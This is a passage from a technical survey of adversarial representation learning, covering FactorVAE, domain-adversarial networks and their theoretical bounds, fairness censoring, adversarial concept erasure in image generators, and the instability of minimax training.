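averaged over the inputs x, where e(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for x and N(0, I) is a standard Gaussian with independent components. The first two terms are the ordinary loss of a variational autoencoder.

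The older β-VAE has no third term and multiplies the second by β > 1. That term, averaged over the inputs, equals

I(x; z) + KL( p(z) ‖ N(0, I) ).

The first part is the information that the code carries about the image, and penalising the second part pushes the code's components towards independence. Raising β penalises both more heavily, so β-VAE loses image detail as the components become more independent. FactorVAE adds a separate penalty on the dependence between components and leaves the weight on the information at 1.

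Kim and Mnih used five datasets, two of which had known factors. One of these has 737,280 images of flat shapes that vary in shape, scale, orientation and position, and the other has 480,000 images of three-dimensional scenes that vary in six factors. The remaining three datasets, of faces, chairs and celebrities, had no known factors, so Kim and Mnih could only inspect how images changed when one component changed. To score models on the first two datasets, they held one factor fixed, varied the rest and found the component that varied least. A simple classifier then predicted the fixed factor from which component this was.

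On the flat shapes, FactorVAE scored about 0.82 at its best setting and β-VAE about 0.73, both with a reconstruction error of about 45. On the three-dimensional scenes, the best scores were similar, but FactorVAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error (3,515 against 3,570). Neither method reliably isolated shape on either dataset.

Because the flat shapes are simple, Kim and Mnih could compare the discriminator's estimate with the true total correlation. The estimate was consistently too low, but the true value still fell during training, and it fell further with a larger γ, so the discriminator gave the encoder a useful direction. Estimating total correlation without a discriminator, from the encoder's Gaussians for a batch, worked less well. With 10 components, the estimates were negative even with 10,000 images, although a divergence cannot be negative.

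Later work found that the gain depends heavily on γ and on the data. Estermann and Wattenhofer (2023), in *DAVA*, showed that the best γ for one dataset can give poor results on another. Their discriminator compares decoded images instead of codes. One set of images is decoded from real codes and the other from codes with independent components. The method adjusts the penalty according to the discriminator's accuracy. The scores below measure how far each component captures a single factor.

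| Dataset | FactorVAE | AnnealedVAE | DAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| AbstractDSprites | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Mpi3d Toy | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

AnnealedVAE, which has no adversary and gradually lets more information into the code, outscored FactorVAE on all three datasets. Both models' scores come from settings of average quality, so they understate what careful tuning could achieve. But there is no obvious way to measure the success of tuning without labelled factors. Estermann and Wattenhofer cite a 2019 proof by Locatello and colleagues that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions.

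Correlated factors are a further difficulty. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) trained models on Shapes3D images in which two factors were correlated, and found that the components remained statistically entangled, more so when the correlation was stronger.

### Independent blocks

A single factor often needs more than one number. The shape of a mouth, for instance, needs many, and there is no reason for them to be independent of one another. To allow for this, one can divide the code into blocks and shuffle whole blocks across the batch, keeping the numbers within each block together. The same derivation then gives the total correlation between blocks. Adding the total correlation inside each block gives the total correlation of all the coordinates, but the penalty now applies only to the part between blocks. If the two Gaussian components above were in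 the same block, their 0.51 nats would not be penalized.

*Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (2019) uses one block for general information and a separate component for each sensitive attribute. *README* (2020) uses three blocks and shuffles them in the same way. Such designs connect independence with removal. If a block b fully determines an attribute and the rest of the code is independent of b, then deleting b removes the attribute completely. But if b captures only part of the attribute, the rest of the code can still reveal it, even if the blocks are independent.

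*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) adds a conditional version of the adversary for attributes that are correlated in the data. Conditional independence requires the blocks to be independent only among examples that share an attribute value, so the attributes themselves can still be correlated. The comparison samples come from shuffling blocks only among those examples.

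*Learning Disentangled Representations via Independent Subspaces* (Awiszus, Ackermann and Rosenhahn, 2019) gave each of five face regions its own block of 128 to 512 numbers. It trained a classifier to tell which block a vector came from, and used another loss to tie each block to its region of the image. The network could swap eyes or mouths between photographs while leaving the rest almost unchanged, and errors were larger without the division into subspaces. But these results cannot show that the blocks were independent, because the classification loss doesn't measure dependence. A classifier can easily distinguish a block from a shifted copy of itself, even though the two are completely dependent.

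### Fewer recordings than sources

Source separation is harder when there are fewer mixed signals than sources. No function, and so no encoder, can then recover the sources from the mixtures at each moment. In Half-AVAE, Wei and Sun drop the encoder and optimise the estimated sources directly, as parameters. A decoder has to reproduce the mixtures from these estimates, and a discriminator compares the estimates with a copy in which each source's time points are shuffled separately.

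The method was tested on three synthetic signals. The table gives the average error after scaling every signal to variance 1. The extra terms mainly make the assumed smoothness of the three sources differ more.

| Method | Error without extra terms | Error with extra terms |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and adversary | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| No encoder, no adversary | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| No encoder, with adversary (Half-AVAE) | 0.52 | 0.23 |

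The errors of 0.52 and 0.23 correspond to average correlations with the true sources of about 0.86 and 0.97. The adversary alone helped slightly, and the extra terms alone barely helped. The large improvement required both, so it depended on prior knowledge that the sources differ in smoothness. With as many mixtures as sources, all three methods recovered the signals and the adversary gave no clear advantage. The evidence is slim because it comes from a single set of three artificial signals.

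Shuffling time points can also miss dependence between sources at different moments. If one source were white noise and another the same noise delayed by one step, their values at any single moment would be independent. A discriminator that receives one moment at a time could not detect that one signal is a delayed copy of the other.

### When real and shuffled codes barely overlap

The density-ratio formula is exact for the ideal discriminator, but a trained one can be far from ideal when the components are strongly dependent. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. They found that estimates usually become inaccurate when the divergence between the two distributions exceeds about 20 nats.

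This happens because the samples become too easy to tell apart. When the true log ratio is 20, the correct discriminator output differs from 1 by about two billionths. If the discriminator gives a log ratio of 30, its loss hardly changes, so training does little to correct the error. But the estimate of total correlation is wrong by 10 nats at that point.

The estimate can also be too high, unlike the underestimate that Kim and Mnih saw. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) considers two Gaussians with variance 1 and means m and −m. The true log ratio is a straight line with slope 2m. But if the two samples don't overlap, a steeper line always fits them better, so the fitted slope grows without limit.

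Adding data is an inefficient way to reduce the error. In a one-dimensional example with one very narrow Gaussian and one broad one, Rhodes and colleagues found that the error fell only linearly as the sample grew exponentially, even though their classifier had the correct form and a single parameter. This agrees with the limit McAllester and Stratos proved. According to experiments in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025), unequal numbers of samples from the two distributions can also cause severe bias. Shuffling avoids this because it produces one artificial code for every real one.

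Rhodes and colleagues also tested the Gaussian example from above, using many independent pairs of variables, each with correlation 0.8. Each pair adds 0.51 nats, and a single classifier became very inaccurate beyond 20 nats, or about 40 pairs. Their method creates a chain of intermediate datasets between the real and the shuffled samples, trains a classifier for each neighbouring pair of datasets and multiplies the resulting ratios. It remained accurate for 160 pairs of variables, which total about 80 nats.

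Later estimators tried to improve on the chain. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that each classifier in the chain trains on intermediate samples but must judge the original ones, and replaces the chain with one classifier for several distributions. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) reports competitive accuracy above 20 nats with a single network evaluation, while methods that step along a path were still unstable with 50. Speed matters more in adversarial training than in a one-off measurement, because every encoder update makes the previous estimate out of date. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared classical, classifier-based and generative estimators and found that each kind won in some settings, but none was best for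 all data.

How often this problem occurs depends on the encoder's design. If one component is an exact function of another, as in x₂ = x₁², the real codes lie on a curve and the total correlation is infinite. The random noise in a variational autoencoder's codes blurs such curves and makes the distributions overlap. Kim and Mnih attribute the stability of their training to this overlap and to the small number of components. They found that a batch of 64 was enough for 10 components, but a much smaller one was not. With several hundred components, even moderate dependence can create a chasm, since 150 pairs with a correlation of only 0.5 add up to a total correlation of more than 21 nats.

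## Domain-adversarial training and the removal of a label

Comparing real codes with shuffled ones needs no labels, but it penalises every dependence between components. A designer often wants to remove only one known attribute, such as the dialect of a post. The adversary can then be an ordinary classifier that predicts this attribute from the whole representation, while the encoder learns to make the predictions fail.

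The best-known version comes from domain adaptation, where a model trains on one kind of data but must work on another. A company might have labelled reviews of books and want to classify unlabelled reviews of kitchen appliances. The book reviews are the source domain and the appliance reviews are the target domain. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) treated the domain as the attribute to remove. They reasoned that a classifier trained on the source should also work on the target if its features contain no information about which domain an input came from.

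### The domain-adversarial neural network

The network has three parts. The encoder, which Ganin and colleagues call the feature extractor, has parameters θ_f and outputs the representation z. A task classifier with parameters θ_y predicts the task label from z. The adversary, a domain classifier with parameters θ_d, predicts from z whether the input came from the source or target domain.

Let L_y be the task classifier's average cross-entropy on source examples, and L_d the domain classifier's average cross-entropy on examples from both domains. The objective is

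E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ · L_d(θ_f, θ_d).

The encoder and the task classifier minimise E, and the domain classifier maximises it by reducing its own error. With learning rate μ, each step makes three updates:

- task classifier: θ_y ← θ_y − μ · ∂L_y/∂θ_y
- domain classifier: θ_d ← θ_d − μλ · ∂L_d/∂θ_d
- encoder: θ_f ← θ_f − μ · (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ · ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

These are the updates for an ordinary network with two outputs, except for the minus sign inside the brackets. With a plus sign, the updates would train the encoder to reduce the domain classifier's loss.

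The gradient reversal layer produces this minus sign without any special optimiser. It sits between the encoder and the domain classifier, leaves z unchanged on the forward pass, and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass. If increasing some component of z would reduce the domain loss, ordinary backpropagation would update the encoder to increase that component, but the reversed gradient updates it to decrease the component. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), an earlier paper by Ganin and Lempitsky, multiplies by −λ instead, which builds the weighting into the layer. With the layer in place, standard gradient descent can train all three parts together, though later work replaced it with Runge–Kutta optimisers to make training more stable.

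In their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues drew half of each batch from each domain. They increased λ gradually because an untrained domain classifier gives noisy gradients. The encoder used λ = 2/(1 + exp(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. This is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through. The domain classifier used λ = 1 throughout, so it always learned at full speed.

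The first experiments showed large gains for some pairs of datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, MNIST-M shows the same digits blended into colour photographs, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. The table gives accuracy on the target dataset. The last column is for networks trained on target labels, which the adversarial method never used.

| Source and target | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial | Trained on target labels |
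|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

The method failed to adapt from MNIST to SVHN, where accuracy stayed at about 25%, no better than without adaptation. Gains on text were small, averaging only 0.2 percentage points across all twelve pairings of four kinds of Amazon review. Ganin and colleagues found that the adversarial network did better than the same network without an adversary in nine pairings, tied in one and did worse in two.

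Choosing λ is also hard without target labels. For the experiments on reviews, Ganin and colleagues used the trained classifier to label the target data, then trained a second network on those labels to adapt in the opposite direction, from target to source. They kept the settings that gave this second network the fewest errors on held-out source data.

### What the game optimises

Let a be the attribute and q(a | z) the probability that the adversary assigns to it. The adversary's average cross-entropy is E[−ln q(a | z)]. Adding and subtracting the logarithm of the true probability p(a | z) splits it into two parts:

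L_d = H(a | z) + E_z[ KL( p(a | z) ‖ q(a | z) ) ].

The second part is the adversary's shortfall, which is never negative and is zero only when its predictions equal the true probabilities. The best possible adversary therefore has a loss of H(a | z). The mutual information is H(a) minus this loss, and H(a) depends only on the data, so raising the best adversary's loss by 0.1 nats removes 0.1 nats of information. For a balanced two-valued attribute, the best adversary's loss can rise to at most ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, which it reaches when z and a are independent.

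A real adversary has some shortfall, so the information left in the representation is

I(z; a) = (0.693 − L_d) + shortfall.

Using the adversary's loss alone underestimates how much information about dialect remains in z. Suppose z has two components, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. When they have the same sign, the post is in dialect A with probability 0.9, and when the signs differ, with probability 0.1. The remaining uncertainty about dialect given z is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats, so z carries 0.368 nats of information about dialect. A linear adversary cannot use this information, because neither component is informative on its own. Its best output is always 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.693 nats and therefore an estimate of zero remaining information. A nonlinear probe trained afterwards could still predict the dialect with 90% accuracy.

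The encoder can also raise the loss by increasing the shortfall. Suppose one component's sign matches the dialect 90% of the time and the adversary has learned this, so its loss is 0.325 nats. If the encoder reverses the sign, the adversary becomes confidently wrong and its loss jumps to 2.08 nats, but z is as informative as before. A loss well above 0.693 nats therefore indicates that the adversary has not adapted to changes in the encoder. Xia and colleagues' penalty, which pushed the adversary's output towards 0.5, does not reward this reversal.

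### A bound on the target error

The argument for removing the domain comes from a theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed in 2006 and 2010. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on the source and the target. The theorem measures the distance between the domains by how differently pairs of classifiers disagree in them:

d(S, T) = 2 · sup | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |,

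where the supremum is over all pairs of classifiers that the task classifier could become. Leaving out the corrections for finite samples, the bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + β.

Here β is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier h* can achieve.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. If h is wrong about a target case, then either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*). The rate of disagreement on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most ½ d(S, T), so P_T(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_S(h ≠ h*) + ½ d(S, T). On the source, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

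Domain-adversarial training reduces the first two terms. The task classifier reduces the source error, and the adversary helps the encoder reduce the distance. In practice, one estimates the distance with the proxy A-distance, 2(1 − 2e), where e is the error of a trained domain classifier on held-out data. It is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 when it is always right. Half the distance is 0.2 at an error of 40% and 0.8 at an error of 10%, where the bound is almost useless. Ganin and colleagues note that the guarantee also requires the domain classifier to be at least as flexible as the task classifier.

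Their experiments show that good transfer does not require a small distance between the domains. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct noisy reviews produced features that made the domains easier to tell apart than the raw text did, but still improved accuracy on the target. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives an upper bound that can be loose. Adding the adversary to these features reduced the distance and improved average accuracy by about one point over a network without an adversary.

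### When invariance raises the target error

The bound's third term, β, depends on the representation, so the encoder can increase it while reducing the distance. The algorithm cannot measure β without target labels. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which β rises from 0 to 1.

In their example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is positive above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is positive below 1½. A classifier that answers "positive" only between −½ and 1½ is perfect in both domains. An encoder that adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs makes both domains cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so no adversary can tell them apart. However, the positive cases now lie in the upper half of the interval for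 the source and in the lower half for the target. Any classifier is therefore wrong about each point in exactly one domain, so its two error rates sum to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source has an error rate of 100% on the target.

A second problem arises when the domains contain different proportions of positive cases. Suppose 50% of source cases and 90% of target cases are positive, and z has exactly the same distribution in both domains. Any classifier that reads z then predicts "positive" at the same rate r in both. If it predicts too few or too many positives, at least that many predictions are wrong, so

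ε_S ≥ |r − 0.5| and ε_T ≥ |r − 0.9|.

By the triangle inequality, ε_S + ε_T ≥ 0.4. A classifier that makes no errors on the source must have r = 0.5, so it misclassifies at least 40% of the target.

This conclusion weakens only gradually when invariance is approximate. If the rate of positive predictions can differ by up to δ between the domains, the two error rates must still sum to at least 0.4 − δ, so perfect accuracy in both domains requires δ to be at least 0.4. The task classifier's output would then reveal information about the domain. Guessing "target" for every positive prediction and "source" for every negative one would be right for 90% of target cases and 50% of source cases, or 70% overall.

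Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound,

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²,

where d_Y and d_Z are the square roots of the Jensen–Shannon divergences, in bits, between the two domains' labels and between their representations. It holds when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. For exact invariance and the proportions above, it gives only 0.07, much less than the direct argument. Using a separate encoder for each domain does not avoid the bound, because it depends only on the resulting distributions of z.

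Their experiments with handwritten and photographed digits fit the theory. Target accuracy rose quickly during the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The label proportions differed between the datasets, as the theory requires. But overfitting to the source could produce the same pattern. Ganin and colleagues had seen a slight decline of this kind on photographs of office objects, and it became much more pronounced when they switched off the domain classifier, so in that case the adversary reduced the decline.

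### Conditional alignment and reweighting

These objections are about matching the overall distribution of z. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) accepts the lower bound and calls algorithms that combine invariance with low source error "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. Its alternative is to match the distributions separately for each label:

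p_S(z | y) = p_T(z | y) for every label y.

Positive cases must then have the same distribution of z in both domains, and so must negative cases, but the proportion of positive cases can differ. The goal changes from I(z; a) = 0 to I(z; a | y) = 0. This also rules out the reversed labels in Zhao and colleagues' example, because the positive cases in the two domains occupy opposite halves of the interval.

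The target labels are missing. One can substitute the task classifier's predictions, but if these are wrong at the start, the adversary will align the wrong groups. In the reversed example, both halves of the interval look identical, so one cannot detect the error from the unlabelled data and has to assume something about how the domains correspond.

Reweighting the source cases corrects the difference in proportions. In the example above, each positive source case would get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each negative case a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted source is then also 90% positive, so aligning it with the target no longer conflicts with accurate classification.

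The weights require the proportion of positives in the target, which one can estimate without target labels if the conditional distributions match. Suppose the classifier detects 90% of positive source cases, wrongly flags 10% of negative ones, and predicts "positive" for 82% of the target. If π is the target's true proportion of positives, then

0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.82,

which gives π = 0.9. A classifier that is no better than chance would make this equation useless, because its predictions would not depend on π.

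### Censored representations and fairness

The same game can remove a protected attribute such as gender, with the groups taking the place of the domains. The domain-adversarial network inspired Edwards and Storkey (2015) to develop this version in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*. Their system has an encoder, a decoder, a task classifier and an adversary that predicts the protected attribute. The encoder minimises a weighted sum of the reconstruction error, the task error and the negative of the adversary's loss. A designer who doesn't know what the representation will be used for can leave out the task term.

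Their criterion for fairness was statistical parity, which means that a classifier gives positive decisions to both groups at the same rate:

P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1).

They call the absolute difference between these rates the discrimination and show that it cannot exceed half the distance between the groups' representations, because a task classifier can also serve as a domain classifier by predicting one group for every positive decision and the other for every negative one. If the best adversary has an error rate of 40% on balanced groups, the discrimination is at most 1 − 2 · 0.4 = 0.2. This bound holds for every task classifier whose decisions the adversary could have reproduced.

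*Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) derives a similar guarantee from the data processing inequality, which states that processing z cannot add information about a:

I(ŷ; a) ≤ I(z; a).

If the right-hand side is zero, every prediction from z satisfies statistical parity, even for tasks nobody had in mind during training. A party that holds sensitive data could therefore release censored vectors without supervising how others use them.

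A small amount of remaining information can still allow a noticeable disparity between groups. Suppose a classifier selects 60% of one group and 40% of another equally large group. Its decisions carry only 0.020 nats of information about the group, so the corresponding adversary loss is 0.673 nats, close to the maximum of 0.693, even though the selection rates differ by 20 percentage points.

Edwards and Storkey tested their method on census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 with gender as the protected attribute, and on hospital records, predicting readmission with race as the protected attribute. In most cases, they found statistically significant improvements over an earlier method that assigned people to clusters. They also removed surnames printed on photographs of faces. For this task, the adversary examined the reconstructed image itself, and training needed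 only separate collections of images with and without text, not matching pairs.

Zhao and colleagues' objections have different consequences for fairness. Task labels are usually available for both groups, so an encoder that reversed one group's labels would have a large task loss. But a classifier that satisfies statistical parity must still make errors if the groups have different proportions of positive labels. If the proportions are 50% and 90%, its error rates on the two groups must sum to at least 0.4. These errors are unwanted in domain adaptation, but a designer concerned with fairness may accept them deliberately, for instance because they believe that the labels reflect past discrimination.

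### Comparisons with ordinary training and newer methods

In recent comparisons, domain-adversarial training can still help, but its advantage over ordinary training depends heavily on the dataset. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, tested it on images with misleading cues, such as the colour of a digit or the background behind a bird. Their method, eX2L, trains a second classifier to predict the misleading cue and penalises the main classifier for relying on the same regions of the image. The table gives each method's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

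| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial | Best eX2L variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 25.1% | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Birds on land or water | 23.7% | 85.4% | 87.5% |
| Dogs on new backgrounds, hard version | 54.9% | 55.4% | 66.3% |

The large gains in the first two rows probably did not come from the adversary alone. Ordinary training sampled images at random, whereas domain-adversarial training sampled equally from each environment. On the bird images, Medina and colleagues also tested five other established methods with balanced sampling by environment or group, and all five scored between 84.4% and 86.0%. These methods use very different penalties, so their similar scores suggest that balanced sampling produced much of the gain. A fair test of the adversary would compare it with ordinary training on equally balanced batches.

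Conditional alignment did not reliably improve on ordinary domain-adversarial training. On the bird images it scored 84.7%, about the same as the ordinary method, but on the coloured digits it scored only 21.0%. Its average accuracy on the digits varied by 24 percentage points between runs, so its theoretical advantage did not make up for the unstable training.

Domain-adversarial training has also been applied to scientific simulations. A network can learn to infer physical quantities from simulated measurements, where the true quantities are known, but real measurements differ from simulated ones. *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (Jang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used a domain adversary to align the two. This method did better than a network trained only on simulations in some settings, but not across all tasks and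 measures.

Their explanation is that alignment can discard the information needed to infer the physical quantities. Their method, SPIN, translates simulated measurements into realistic ones and back, and requires that the original quantities remain predictable after both translations. SPIN produced more consistent improvements for a pendulum, a wind tunnel and an optical system. Jang and colleagues and Medina and colleagues both compared domain-adversarial training with their own methods, so neither comparison is neutral.

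Invariance also has only a partial role in theory for domains that are absent from training. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an error bound in which one term shrinks as the number of training domains, the invariance and the curvature of the representation space increase. In most of the paper's experiments, greater curvature reduced the gap between training and target error. The experiments used ordinary classifiers, so they don't show how well an adversary would produce the required invariance.

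### Erasing a concept from an image generator

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial training to remove a concept from a text-to-image model. Such a model has a text encoder, which turns a prompt into one vector per token (a word or part of a word), and an image generator, which makes an image from these vectors. *TEA* retrains only the text encoder, to make prompts for explicit images produce harmless ones.

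They used a language model to write 50 explicit prompts and five harmless alternatives, or anchors, for each. A discriminator learns to distinguish the token vectors of explicit prompts from those of anchors, and the encoder learns to make the explicit prompts' vectors look like the anchors'. A second loss keeps the anchors' vectors close to their original values, since the encoder could otherwise match the two groups by damaging both. Training took about five seconds for the older of the two Stable Diffusion models they tested.

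The theory resembles the Ben-David bound but has no β term. Let h(z) be the probability that the frozen generator produces an explicit image from the vectors z. The same function h applies to both kinds of prompt, so

(risk on explicit prompts) ≤ (risk on anchors) + ½ d,

where d is the distance between their representations. The reversed-label problem cannot occur, because identical vectors lead to the same distribution of images whatever the prompt was. The distance must, however, account for every classifier that compares h(z) with a threshold, and h depends on the entire image generator. The actual discriminator is a two-layer network that examines one token at a time, so fooling it does not guarantee a small d.

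The main evidence is therefore experimental. Farashah and colleagues used three collections of prompts designed to get around safety measures and counted an attack as successful if a detector found nudity in the image. DES and AdvUnlearn are earlier methods that also change the text encoder, while ESD and SPM change the image generator. FID measures a distance between distributions of images, where lower values indicate less damage to harmless images.

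| Method, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Successful attacks | FID | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.6% | – | – |
| SPM | 82.8% | 5.5 | 1.2 hours |
| ESD | 32.6% | 12.0 | 0.7 hours |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4% | 14.4 | 15 hours |
| DES | 1.2% | 14.1 | 90 seconds |
| TEA | 1.1% | 14.0 | 5 seconds |

TEA, DES and AdvUnlearn all block nearly every attack, so TEA's advantage is mostly speed. The difference in protection was larger on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, where TEA reduced the success rate of attacks from 42.8% to 7.5% and DES reduced it to 24.9%. TEA also damaged harmless images somewhat more than DES on that model, with an FID of 11.0 compared with 8.9.

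Aligning every token was important. When Farashah and colleagues applied the discriminator only to the words that expressed the concept, the success rate of one type of attack rose from 1.2% to 28.3%. The encoder's attention copies information between positions, so in "a nude woman in a forest" the vector for "forest" also reflects the earlier word "nude". The image generator can use this information even after the vector for "nude" has changed.

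To check the representations directly, they trained linear classifiers at each layer to separate explicit prompts from anchors, using each prompt's averaged token vectors. The proxy A-distance, which measures how separable the two groups are, fell at every transformer layer and fell most in the final ones. Explicit prompts remained easy to separate from unrelated captions, so the encoder had not made all prompts alike. But a linear test on averaged vectors would miss nonlinear differences and differences between individual tokens.

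The method can also remove several concepts at once, though this somewhat degrades related ones. After the method erased ten celebrities together, a face-recognition system identified them in fewer than 1% of images. Recognition of 100 other celebrities fell from 89.8% in the original model to 82.6%. Farashah and colleagues also tested attackers who could read the model's weights and optimise prompts against them. The strongest attack recovered an erased celebrity in 4% of cases. They did not test attackers who fine-tune the model on a few new examples to restore a concept.

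## Why the training game is unstable

The guarantees in the previous sections describe where an adversarial game should end, assuming that each network reaches its best response to the other. In practice, each network takes small gradient steps while the other keeps changing, and these steps can circle the end point or move away from it.

Ordinary training is more stable because it follows the gradient of a single loss. With exact gradients and a small enough learning rate, every step lowers that loss, so training cannot cycle. A minimax game has no loss that both networks lower, because the encoder's step reduces the objective and the adversary's step increases it. Each step also changes the gradient that the other network follows next.

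### The game f(x, y) = xy

The smallest example gives each side one parameter. The encoder's parameter x minimises xy and the adversary's parameter y maximises it. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). With learning rate μ, simultaneous steps are

x′ = x − μy and y′ = y + μx.

Squaring and adding these makes the cross terms cancel:

x′² + y′² = (1 + μ²)(x² + y²).

Every step therefore moves away from the equilibrium, whatever the learning rate. At μ = 0.1 the squared distance grows by 1% a step. After 100 steps it is 2.70 times larger, so the distance is 1.64 times larger.

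With infinitely small steps, the parameters would follow a circle around the equilibrium and stay at a constant distance. A finite step follows the tangent to that circle and lands outside it. Reducing the learning rate only slows the drift. At μ = 0.01, covering the same length of path takes 1,000 steps and still increases the distance from the equilibrium by 5%.

If the steps alternate instead, the adversary responds to the encoder's new parameter, so y′ = y + μx′ and x² + y² − μxy never changes. For any learning rate below 2, the parameters stay on an ellipse, so they neither diverge nor converge. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) proved in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that the average of the alternating points approaches the equilibrium, while the average of the simultaneous points diverges.

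They also studied extrapolation, which takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update from the original point. The table compares these methods from a starting point of (1, 0) with μ = 0.1. Its last row shows Heun's method, which averages the gradients at the current point and the trial point.

| Method | Squared distance after one step | Distance after 100 steps |
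|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | × 1.01 | 1.64 |
| Alternating steps | Rises and falls | Between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Continuous path | Unchanged | 1.00 |
| Extrapolation | × 0.9901 | 0.61 |
| Heun's method | × 1.000025 | 1.001 |

The advantage of alternating steps extends beyond this example. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) compared several gradient methods and found that, in most cases, the alternating version converges whenever the simultaneous one does, usually faster. Gradient reversal is convenient because one backward pass updates all the networks, but this normally makes the steps simultaneous and therefore less stable.

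### Domain-adversarial training as a three-player game

*Domain Adversarial Training: A Game Perspective* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) extended this kind of analysis to the domain-adversarial network by treating the encoder, task classifier and domain classifier as three players, each with its own loss function.

They defined a solution as a local Nash equilibrium, a point where no player can lower its cost by slightly changing only its own parameters. A global equilibrium may not exist, because the costs of neural networks are not convex. Even a global equilibrium can be a poor solution for players that cooperate, as the encoder and the task classifier do. In one of their examples, two players share the cost ½(w₁² + 4w₁w₂ + w₂²). At (0, 0), neither player can lower the cost alone, but moving together to (−1, 1) lowers it from 0 to −1. Their convergence results require a stricter equilibrium,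 which excludes this case.

Near such an equilibrium, the parameters' deviation from it is a combination of patterns, each with a complex eigenvalue a + ib. The real part a is negative and sets how quickly the pattern shrinks, while b sets how quickly it rotates. For a single loss, b is zero because the matrix of second derivatives is symmetric. Reversing the adversary's gradient breaks that symmetry, so b can be nonzero.

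In continuous time, a negative a is enough for convergence. Gradient descent instead multiplies the pattern by 1 + μ(a + ib) at each step, and this factor has a size below 1 only if

μ < −2a / (a² + b²).

Fast rotation thus requires a very small learning rate. For xy, a = 0 and b = 1, so no learning rate works. Acuna and colleagues derived nearly the same limit, with b² − a² in the denominator, from a differential equation that approximates gradient descent. In their worked example, a = −3 and b ≈ 99, which gives a limit of about 0.0006. (They print 0.0062, ten times what their formula gives.)

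They proposed replacing gradient descent with Runge–Kutta solvers, which evaluate the gradient at several points per step to follow the continuous path more closely. Heun's method is a second-order version. Their analysis, which ignores higher-order terms, puts no upper limit on its learning rate. Applying Heun's method directly to the worked example, however, gives a limit of about 0.0067, eleven times that of gradient descent. If the continuous path only circles the equilibrium, as it does for xy, following it more closely does not lead to the equilibrium.

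The experiments support the method more strongly than the theory does. On a transfer task between two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, each optimiser used the best settings found for it in a search.

| Optimiser | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 86.7% |
| Gradient descent | 90.0% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 93.2% |
| Consensus optimisation (also penalises large gradients) | 93.8% |
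| Runge–Kutta, second order | 95.3% |
| Runge–Kutta, fourth order | 95.9% |

Extrapolation converges on xy but did worst because training diverged at learning rates above 0.006. The search selected settings by their accuracy on labelled target data, which a real user of domain adaptation would not have.

The largest gain came from adapting simulated images to real ones. With a more recent domain-adversarial method, the second-order solver raised accuracy from 72.9% to 76.4% and needed 10,500 iterations instead of 29,500. Each iteration took longer, 0.49 seconds compared with 0.26 in a separate timing test. At those speeds, training would take about two thirds as long overall. With the original domain-adversarial network, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 73.8%. Average accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 76.3% to 78.1%, though the baseline figure came from another paper.

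### Momentum and damping

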